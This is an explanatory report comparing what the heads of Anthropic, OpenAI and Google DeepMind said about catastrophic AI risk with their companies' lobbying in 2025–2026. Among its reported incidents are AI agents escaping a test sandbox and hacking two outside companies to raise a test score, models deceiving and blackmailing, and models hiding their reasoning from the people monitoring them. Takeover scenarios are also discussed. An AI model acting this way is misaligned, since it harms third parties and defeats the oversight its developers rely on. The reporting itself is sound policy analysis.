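# AI Lab Leaders' Warnings of Catastrophe and Their Companies' Lobbying in 2025

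## What were the three companies arguing about in 2025?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their leaders in 2025 were Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Sam Altman at OpenAI and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind. All three had publicly warned that advanced AI carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of mass death or very large damage, through misuse or because people lose control of the systems. Their companies also lobbied over AI rules that year. They disagreed over whether Congress should override the states' AI laws, over the safety bills that some states were writing, and over which countries could buy American AI chips.

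### The companies and the people who ran them

Anthropic makes Claude, a family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Pasricha's *The People With Power at AI Pioneer Anthropic* lists Amazon and Google among its backers, and Google also owns one of the other two companies. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees with no financial stake in the company choose part of its board and will eventually choose a majority.

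OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent most of 2025 negotiating a new corporate structure. It completed the change in October, when its for-profit arm also became a public benefit corporation. Microsoft ended up with a 27% stake worth around $135 billion, Fortune (2025) reported. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control with a slightly smaller stake, which OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, valued at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025). OpenAI aimed to become a key technology platform for consumers and enterprises, which would take billions of dollars in new capital, according to a separate Fortune (2025) article.

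Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Hassabis founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014, according to Reuters' *UK must have global ambition in AI, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025). DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which Alphabet puts into products that existed long before them. In its 2025 proxy statement, Alphabet pointed to AI in Search and called AI central to its growing Cloud business. Hassabis was chief executive throughout 2025. He stepped down in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026).

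Hassabis does not set Google's policy positions, which matters for any comparison of warnings with lobbying. According to Google's *Transparency* page, Karan Bhatia, the head of government affairs and public policy, oversees the US policy team and works with Kent Walker, the chief legal officer, who reports to Google's chief executive. A committee of independent directors reviews the lobbying every year. DeepMind has no role in this structure. It can speak on policy through its own head of policy and public affairs, Owen Larter, according to Lawfare's *Owen Larter* page, but the parent company signs Google's filings.

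The distance between Hassabis and Google showed early in 2025. In February, Hassabis said in an interview at the AI Action Summit in Paris that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it gets to keep the technology safe (Axios, *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). A month later, Google's published summary of its advice to the White House closed with a line from US Vice President JD Vance's speech at the same summit, about the chance to "catch lightning in a bottle". The company was probably not contradicting itself, since these were two offices with different jobs speaking a month apart. Only Hassabis has that defence, because Altman and Amodei headed their own companies, with no parent above them, and must themselves explain any gap between what they said and what their companies filed.

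### Washington changes course

The companies were addressing a government that had just reversed its AI policy. President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023, concerned "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, according to the statutory notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. He also told agencies to review everything they had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* described the change as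 a move from a risk-averse approach to "full-throttle acceleration", with beating China as a major priority.

Companies adjusted their language accordingly. When the White House asked the public for advice on the plan, Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission it reviewed. Companies that wanted the government to test models for dangerous capabilities could present testing as national security, and those that wanted fewer rules could say that rules would slow America down. The wording of a 2025 filing is therefore weak evidence of what the company believed about catastrophic risk, and its specific requests are better evidence.

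### Preemption

Under preemption, federal law prevails over state law where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from legislating on a subject at all. This became urgent for AI companies because of the number of bills in the states. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, counted more than 700 state AI bills in March 2025. The industry used the word "patchwork" for the result, many differing state laws in force at once.

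The case for preemption is that a developer trains one model and releases it in every state, so it must either satisfy all the state laws together or build to the strictest. Google added that frontier models raise national security questions, which are a federal responsibility. The case against preemption is that Congress had passed no general law on the safety of frontier models, so if it overrode the state laws without replacing them, no safety statute would apply to the companies.

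So the dispute is about what replaces the state laws. Congress could write a national standard and displace state rules on the same subject. It could also block state laws without replacing them, as a 2025 proposal would have done by barring states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Axios reported that TechNet, a technology trade group, asked the White House for something in between, a moratorium on state laws about frontier model development "until national standards are adopted". Without a deadline for those standards, the moratorium could have lasted as long as Congress failed to agree on them. "We support a federal framework" can mean any of these unless the speaker says what the framework would contain.

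### State safety laws

Many of those 700 bills covered subjects such as deepfakes or automated hiring. Far fewer dealt with catastrophic risk, and the ones the three companies argued over in 2025 came from California and New York.

Such a law can work in two ways. Under pre-release approval, a government body must license or clear a model before the developer may release it, much as aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers. Under a transparency rule, the developer doesn't need permission but must publish its safety framework, which explains how it looks for catastrophic risks in its models and limits them. It may also have to publish test results. California and New York lawmakers leaned towards transparency in 2025.

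The big developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but a company can rewrite a voluntary document whenever a competitor gets ahead. A legal duty lets a state attorney general hold the company to what it wrote. Google objected, telling the White House that forced disclosure could expose trade secrets and give attackers "a roadmap" around a model's safeguards, according to Just Security. Whether that objection holds depends on how much detail a law demands, since a summary of test results helps an attacker far less than a description of how the safeguards work.

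### Export controls and the Diffusion Rule

US export controls limit which advanced chips and model weights companies may sell or send to which countries. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The US had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022. By 2025 officials worried about chips reaching China through third countries, and in its last days the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, which was meant to close that route.

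It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, were in Tier 1 and could buy chips without limit. Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, and officials would refuse licences for exports to them by default. Tier 2 was everyone else, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same tier as Yemen. Tier 2 also included NATO members such as Poland and the Baltic states.

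Tier 2 countries could still buy a good deal. The government measured purchases in total processing performance, a gauge of computing power, which analysts often convert into numbers of the Nvidia H100, then the standard chip for training AI. The rule left several routes open, which White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and CSIS set out:

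| Route into a Tier 2 country | Limit, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Small orders, with no licence | About 1,700, outside the country's cap |
| Ordinary purchases | About 50,000 per country through 2027 |
| Ordinary purchases, where the government had signed a security agreement with the US | About 100,000 per country |
| A vetted company from a Tier 2 country | About 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
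| A vetted company from the US or another Tier 1 country | No more than 7% of its worldwide AI computing in any one Tier 2 country |

American companies with the vetted status also had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States.

The caps limited total processing performance, so they allowed fewer chips of newer, more powerful types. Officials set the ordinary cap at 790 million units per country, or about 50,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 units each. CSIS calculated that the same cap allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 13,000 of the GB300s that followed. This was still plenty for most countries; CSIS noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 older, weaker chips. But it was a serious obstacle for Malaysia, which was on course to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026.

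The rule also applied directly to frontier developers. It restricted the export of weights for the most advanced closed models, which developers keep private, and set security standards for storing them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt. CSIS thought this exemption created a perverse incentive, since a Tier 2 country that wanted to escape American control could turn to open models, many of them Chinese.

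Supporters and critics disagreed mainly over how buyers would react. If Tier 2 governments could not get chips elsewhere, the caps would keep frontier training in friendly countries and leave fewer chips for smugglers. If they could turn to Huawei or pool their efforts, Washington would lose customers and influence without slowing China much. CSIS thought Huawei could not fill the gap in the short term and worried more that Tier 2 countries would gradually drift away from the United States.

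The AI diffusion rule never took full effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* had given companies 120 days from publication to comply with most of it, but the Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline. The Commerce Department complained in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries that it "downgraded" to second-tier status. The department promised a replacement and has since ruled out reviving the old rule, calling it "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. When the three companies sent their advice to the White House in March,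 the rule was still two months from taking full effect, and all three wanted to change it, in different ways.

### How a company makes its position known

Interviews with a chief executive are a company's most visible statements, but they commit it to the least. The reporter picks the questions, the answers stay general, and no official has to act on them. Statements made through other channels matter more but get less attention.

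Formal filings are the easiest to compare, because a government office publishes a question, anyone may answer by a deadline, and the office posts the answers. The White House science office requested comments on the Action Plan on February 6, 2025, and NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to* page collects the replies. Policy and legal staff usually draft such documents for the officials who will read them. Testimony before a legislature is riskier for the witness, because lawmakers ask follow-up questions on the record. Letters about a particular bill are often the most revealing, because a general wish for "sensible regulation" is not enough and the company has to name the clauses it wants changed.

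Companies also speak through trade associations. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* (2025) lists TechNet, NetChoice, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI developers set up to work on safety. It also lists the American Civil Liberties Union and Public Knowledge, which often oppose large technology companies. Paying a group is therefore poor proof that a company agrees with it, and Google states that it does not endorse everything these groups advocate. Still, when TechNet asks for a moratorium on state laws, its members benefit from the request without having to make it in their own names.

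Companies that employ lobbyists report to Congress every quarter how much they spent and which bills and issues they worked on, but they don't have to report which side they took. The totals can also mislead. According to *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View* (2025) by Campaign for Accountability, a critic of Google, the company uses a legal strategy that keeps its executives' own lobbying out of the disclosures. That gap would matter here because executives do lobby. Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration on his proposal for a US standards body before publishing it in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which called the document a personal manifesto.

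Campaign money is the most direct channel. US companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so their employees pool personal donations in a political action committee (PAC), such as Google's NetPAC. In 2025 Google extended NetPAC's giving to some state candidates. Many states also let companies donate directly to state candidates. A super PAC may raise unlimited sums from companies and individuals and spend them on elections, as long as it acts independently of the candidates. Google stated on its transparency page, last updated in February 2026, that it had so far chosen not to use company money to independently support or oppose any candidate.

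## Did the three leaders keep warning of catastrophe?

Yes, all three did. Amodei's warnings became more detailed and more urgent, Hassabis's changed little until 2026, and Altman gave his strongest warnings when asked what he feared.

### What they signed in 2023

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that the world should treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* page lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as signatories. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed.

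Signing committed them to very little. The sentence contained no probability, no date, no account of how AI might kill everyone, and no request to stop building anything. The center kept it short so that people who found the subject hard to raise could at least acknowledge it together. Earlier that year, Altman had criticized an open letter that called for a pause in AI development because it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) remarked that the new statement was hardly more nuanced but left out the contentious call for a pause.

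Six weeks later, at a conference in Utah, Amodei guessed that things would go "really well" but saw a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that they would go wrong, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. He said that bias and misinformation were already present, and that within a couple of years people might misuse models that were good at science. He expected the danger of systems escaping human control to come later, and told the audience not to "freak out" about it yet.

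### The record from February 2025 to January 2026

Some of OpenAI's warnings in this period came from the company and not from Altman personally, so the table marks them separately.

| Date | Speaker and setting | Danger named | Probability or timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Hassabis, interview at the Paris summit | A race that makes AI harder to keep safe; misuse | None |
| Feb 2025 | Amodei, public statement on the same summit | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse; AI acting on its own | "Country of geniuses" possibly by 2026–27 |
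| Apr 2025 | Hassabis, TIME interview | Misuse; loss of control | Risk "unknown"; human-level AI in 5–10 years |
| Jun 2025 | Altman, personal blog | Unsolved safety problems, in general terms | Superintelligence "close" |
| Jul 2025 | Altman, bankers and regulators at the Federal Reserve | Hostile use of superintelligence; loss of control; creeping dependence | None |
| Sep 2025 | Amodei, Axios summit in Washington | Things going "really, really badly" | 25% |
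| Nov 2025 | OpenAI, company website | Superintelligence, "potentially catastrophic" | Significant AI discoveries from 2028 |
| Dec 2025 | Hassabis, Axios summit in San Francisco | Cyberattacks on energy and water | Perhaps already starting |
| Dec 2025 | OpenAI, public warning | Hacking with its next models | "High" risk |
| Jan 2026 | Amodei and Hassabis, joint session in Davos | Loss of control; bioterrorism; misuse by states | Amodei 1–2 years, perhaps longer; Hassabis 5–10 |
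| Jan 2026 | Amodei, long essay | Five dangers, including AI takeover | Powerful AI possible in 1–2 years |

### Dario Amodei

In a February 2025 statement published by Anthropic, Amodei called the Paris AI Action Summit a "missed opportunity". He expected AI systems to amount to a new country of highly intelligent people appearing on the world stage, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He warned that terrorists and other groups outside government might use such systems to make weapons of mass destruction, and that the systems might also act dangerously on their own. For the second risk, he cited Anthropic research that had found models can learn to deceive their users even when the training looks innocuous. He had described loss of control as a distant risk in 2023, but he now thought the systems that worried him could arrive in as little as a year.

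In May, Amodei told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The warning drew a lot of attention, and Axios' *A white-collar bloodbath* (2025) contrasted it with Altman's "realistic optimism". But mass unemployment is not a catastrophic risk in the sense used here, so the warning is weak evidence about whether Amodei's fear of catastrophe had grown. A remark he made in the same period, reported in Axios' *What if they're right?* (2025), is more relevant. He said everyone assumes that both the optimists and the doomers are exaggerating, and nobody asks what happens if they aren't.

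On September 17, 2025, Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei asked Amodei on stage in Washington for his "p(doom)", industry slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% and "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *There's a 25% chance that things go really, really badly* (2025).

That number was Amodei's estimate for bad outcomes generally, which would presumably include a permanent dictatorship. VandeHei had asked about extinction, and people often misquote the number as Amodei's estimate of that. The two percentages also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was plainly speaking in round numbers. Axios noted that he had given 25% before. The increase from the "10% or 20%" of 2023 is therefore weak evidence that he had grown more alarmed, although it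 does rule out that he had quietly lowered his estimate.

He also insisted that he was an optimist. In an interview that Fortune (2025) covered in August, he called the charge that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". He spoke of his father, who died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next few years. He had expressed both hope and alarm in 2023 too, so his optimism does not necessarily mean that he had softened his position.

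In January 2026 Amodei and Hassabis spoke together at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to the Forum's transcript, Amodei said "My take has not changed" and later described the pace of progress as "such a crisis" that people should be devoting almost all their effort to it. He thought AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months, and he expected it to then speed up the building of better AI.

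Days later, on January 26, Amodei published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which was 38 pages long according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). He asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to think about it as a national security adviser would. He would worry that the country was hostile. Even if it was obedient, terrorists might use it to cause destruction, or a dictator or company might use it to seize power. It could wreck the economy while behaving peacefully, and it would change the world so fast that some effects would be impossible to foresee.

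In the part on hostile AI, Amodei pointed to deception, blackmail and cheating by existing AI systems to counter the claim that a machine trained to follow instructions has no reason to turn on anyone. He also disputed the argument that power helps with nearly every goal, so training an AI to reach many different goals will inevitably teach it to seek power. He said its supporters mistake a vague argument for proof, and that real models pick up a jumble of humanlike motives from the text they learn from and don't pursue one goal single-mindedly.

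His own view, which relied on neither assumption, was that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behavior will be persistent and destructive, and that more capable models can do more damage with it. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it must defeat everyone else. He thought this was a real risk, though not inevitable "or even probable".

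Amodei wrote that politicians had shifted from worrying about AI to promoting it, while the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". He also thought humanity's odds were good if it acted carefully, and he warned readers not to take the essay as a statement of likelihood. His warnings became sharper mostly in their detail and dates, but the odds he gave hardly changed.

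### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis avoided numbers. In a February 2025 interview in Paris, he warned about the AI race and spoke mainly about the lack of international rules. He compared the problem to climate change, on which cooperation seemed to be shrinking, and told Axios that this "doesn't bode well". He supported open source AI but also worried that it made it harder to keep powerful systems away from people who wanted to do harm.

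Hassabis gave the clearest account of his thinking in April, in an interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He named two risks. People could misuse AI, for instance by turning a system built to find cures into one that finds toxins, and systems that can improve themselves could be hard to control. Perrigo asked whether AI would seek power and escape control by default or only in a rare worst case. "The risks are unknown," Hassabis answered. Winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, disagreed on the question, and he took this to mean that nobody knew enough to put a number on the risk. He saw some evidence that control might be easier than the pessimists feared, but he still called the risk significant and wanted research to measure it in advance.

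Hassabis's position is more careful than Amodei's and easier for a Google executive to hold, but he had a scientific reason for refusing to give a number. His boss, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai, was hardly more reassuring. He said on a podcast in 2025 that he was optimistic about the doom scenarios but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high", according to Axios's report on Amodei's 25% estimate.

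Hassabis did retreat on a related matter, the military use of AI. When he joined Google, he secured a pledge that the company would never use DeepMind's technology for military or weapons purposes. By 2025 Google had dropped the pledge and was selling its AI to militaries. Hassabis denied that he had compromised, arguing that the world had become more dangerous and that democracies could no longer assume they would win. He may be right about that, but he lists misuse as one of his two main fears, and he had given up a specific barrier against one form of it.

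In December he spoke of "catastrophic outcomes" at an Axios event in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025). His example was cyberattacks on energy and water systems, which he thought were "probably almost already happening now", though not yet with very sophisticated AI. This danger was smaller and more immediate than the risk of extinction in the statement he signed in 2023. He still thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the mental abilities of a human, was five to ten years away and would need one or two more big breakthroughs.

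At Davos a month later, Hassabis called the technical risk "very tractable" if researchers had enough time and worked together. He thought it would be much harder to make AI systems safe if rival projects raced each other. He suggested that a "slightly slower pace" than he was predicting might be good for society, though it would require coordination. Amodei also wished for Hassabis's longer timeline but didn't expect it.

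Hassabis's tone became more urgent later in 2026. At Google's developer conference in May, he said humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", the singularity being the point at which AI begins improving itself faster than people can follow. He told Axios afterwards that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026). In July he proposed a US standards body that, according to Axios, would be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown, whereas in February 2025 he had offered no plan for cooperation.

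### Sam Altman and OpenAI

Altman's record is the least consistent of the three. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of the essay describes the benefits he expects, including cheaper intelligence, faster science, and robots that build other robots. He did write that developers must first solve the alignment problem, which he defined as reliably getting AI to act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps users scrolling. He didn't mention extinction, and he closed by hoping that the world would pass through superintelligence "smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully".

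A blogger complained in *Thanks For the Memos* that Altman was trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine. That is a little unfair, since Altman also predicted that "some things will go really wrong". But someone who had read only Altman's essay would not guess that he had once ranked AI with nuclear war.

Altman sounded quite different the next month. On July 22, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital, an attendee asked what kept him up at night. His answer fills more than two pages of the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He worried most that an enemy of the United States would get superintelligence first and use it to attack the power grid or the financial system, or to design a bioweapon, before anyone else had an AI strong enough to defend them. He said OpenAI kept warning about its models'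 growing abilities in biology and cybersecurity, but "the world is not taking us seriously".

Altman worried less about loss of control, although he called it "a very grave concern if it came to pass". He also described a danger that involved no malice. AI might become so capable, and people so used to relying on it, that they would let it make their decisions without understanding its reasons. He used chess as an example. For a short while after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human working with a computer played better than the computer alone, but then computers became so good that the human only made the play worse. Altman wondered what would happen when a US president could do no better than follow ChatGPT's recommendation.

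Altman may have been more reassuring in the essay than at the conference because he chose the essay's subject himself, while other people chose the questions there. The difference in audience seems a weaker explanation, because he also shared his fears with the public the week of the conference, on the comedian Theo Von's podcast, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*.

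OpenAI used stronger language that autumn. On November 6, its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic". The company wrote that nobody should deploy such systems without being able to align and control them, and said the whole field might need to slow down. But it applied these warnings only to future systems. For AI at roughly the level of 2025, it wanted minimal new rules and no patchwork of state laws, so a reader could accept the warnings and still conclude that lawmakers did not need to act yet.

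A month later, OpenAI warned of a more immediate danger when it said its next models would pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) recorded this as a credible hazard because the models might help attackers exploit unknown software flaws or carry out complex intrusions. OpenAI gave the warning before any harm had occurred.

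### Where the warnings softened

It is hard to compare how often the three leaders warned of catastrophe, because reporters choose whom to ask, and they ask Amodei about it more because of his reputation. Even so, Amodei raised the subject unprompted more than the others, in a statement and a very long essay. Hassabis mostly raised it in interviews. Altman's only long piece of his own in this period, *The Gentle Singularity*, was the mildest text any of the three produced.

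The leaders largely stopped using the word "extinction", but Amodei still wrote about AI exterminating humanity and described ways it might happen. Hassabis talked about control and misuse, and the one catastrophe he described in detail in December was an attack on infrastructure. Altman described people gradually handing decisions to AI, which is a slow, nonviolent kind of takeover.

All three, however, were far more specific than in 2023. They named weapons, targets and mechanisms, and two gave timelines short enough to check. The clearest case of softening is therefore Altman's June essay, but his remarks at the Federal Reserve weeks later show that his emphasis had changed more than his views.

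### The call to ban superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement that gave the leaders a chance to go further. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The signers were unusually varied, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*. The announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also listed five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

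The organizers and the press did not name Altman, Amodei or Hassabis among the signatories. The organizers would surely have named the head of a frontier developer first if one had signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists, signed both this statement and the one from 2023.

The difference can be explained by what each statement asked of the companies. Signing the 2023 sentence didn't require a leader's company to change anything, whereas the ban would have stopped its main project. Altman had written in June that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company."

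Refusing to sign doesn't prove that the leaders were insincere. A person can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and also that a ban would fail because rivals would ignore it. Amodei made roughly this argument at Davos, after the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him that he could "just slow down". He answered that adversaries of the US were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. He thought that if the US stopped selling them chips, the only race left would be between companies like his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that they could work that out. His position is coherent, but it implies that others must act before Anthropic has to.

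### The staff speak up

People inside the companies had worried for years. By June 2025, Axios had counted at least ten who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology. In 2026, many of those who stayed began to voice their concerns together.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. They wanted the means to slow down if it ever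 became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they were not yet asking for a slowdown.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. By August 2 the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Google's number is low for a company many times the size of Anthropic, although most Google employees don't work on frontier AI and the letter may have circulated less there.

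Amodei signed the letter himself, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and so did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter is hard to treat as a revolt against management when its signers included one company's chief executive and another's chief scientist.

Altman was moving the same way. He described the Hugging Face incident, which forced OpenAI to pause training, as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", he told a podcast, to give society time to harden itself against the new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This was much more cautious than hoping for an uneventful passage. But he was still enthusiastic, and in remarks that Fortune (2026) reported the same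 week, he was already thinking about what would come after superintelligence.

In *An Alien Mind*, which OpenAI published on September 6, 2026, Pachocki went further than his boss. He called for "extreme caution" and wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Pachocki reported that OpenAI's main way of checking its models was getting weaker. The company reads the reasoning that models write out before answering. It tries not to reward or punish that text during training, so that a model has no incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models now mix their private reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki, who was responsible for OpenAI's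 research, thought the whole field should be ready to slow down, but he admitted that the company was steering its research towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

Two days later, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and his resignation made the news. He had spent several years at OpenAI, where he helped train some of its most advanced models, and had moved to Anthropic only months earlier because of its reputation for safety. The journalist Amrith Ramkumar explained on PBS that Coxon left after concluding that no company could do this work safely under pressure from competitors and the race with China. Coxon put the chance that AI ends humanity at roughly 10% and wanted the government to step in. "No other human activity poses this level of danger," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

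According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, then estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10%, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". The marketing theory has some logic, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. But Hubinger's figure was lower than the one Amodei had been giving for more than a year, and about the same as Amodei's in 2023, when Anthropic was much smaller. The theory fits Coxon even less well, because he was telling the public that Anthropic could not make this technology safe either.

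By early October, David Robinson, a senior safety employee who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

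## Did they still want governments to regulate them?

A leader can fear an AI catastrophe and still oppose giving governments the power to make companies like OpenAI slow down. In 2025 Altman warned the Senate against heavy-handed government approval of AI, Hassabis favored regulation in general terms, and Amodei's company asked for transparency rules. By the end of 2026 Hassabis and Amodei both wanted someone outside the companies to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. Altman's position had changed less, but he was giving the government models to review before release.

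### Altman before the Senate

On May 16, 2023, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. The agency could revoke the license of a company that ignored its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. This went beyond pre-release approval because a company would have needed permission to do the work as well as to sell the result.

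Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by attacking the Biden administration's approach. He objected even to official guidance documents and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). Altman took up Cruz's contrast between American freedom and European rules, saying, "I don't want to live in Europe either."

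Cruz asked Altman about a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI, and Altman answered that it "would be disastrous". Minutes later, when asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no. He added that "some policy is good" but that he now feared it going too far.

Some press summaries made Altman's first answer broader than it was. Tech Policy Press, which published the transcript, wrote in its introduction that he had called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Vetting could mean a company's own tests or an outside audit, but Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed form of government permission. Altman did not reject every check on a model before release.

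He had still retreated a long way from his 2023 position. He did not describe a lighter kind of approval, though he could have if only the heavy-handed kind worried him. He was cool even towards technical standards from NIST, a federal agency with no power to enforce them, saying, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Later he called for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The agency he had proposed two years earlier would not meet that condition, because any rule that can stop a release will sometimes slow a company down.

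His written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), is better evidence of his priorities because he prepared it without anyone questioning him. Of its roughly 1,340 words, one paragraph of 42 words (about 3%) is about safety. In it, Altman mentioned "new risk areas" without naming any and pointed to OpenAI's own testing and transparency. More than 500 words are about falling costs, future products and the infrastructure that AI would need. He did not ask for any regulation, even though he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI while Trump was still in office.

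The committee had chosen competitiveness as its subject, which explains some of the imbalance, and Cruz would have resisted a witness who asked for a licensing agency. But Altman was forecasting human-level AI within four years, and in 2023, when the technology was much weaker, he had thought it needed a regulator.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis had no proposal as specific as Altman's to retreat from. In an article for Fortune (2024), he and James Manyika, a Google executive, supported work towards a regulatory framework that "fosters innovation". In June 2025 he told Wired (2025) that it could be "very bad" if people built the first advanced systems unsafely or gave them the wrong values. That year he wanted regulation that was "smart", international and nimble enough to keep up with the research, but he doubted that countries would agree on it.

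Calling for "smart" regulation commits nobody to anything, since everyone who wants regulation wants it to be smart. The condition that regulation be international mattered more. There is a good argument for that condition, because a rule in one country may move the dangerous work to another. But a government that waits for its rivals to agree may never regulate, so Hassabis could support regulation on these terms without accepting any rule that a legislature could pass at the time.

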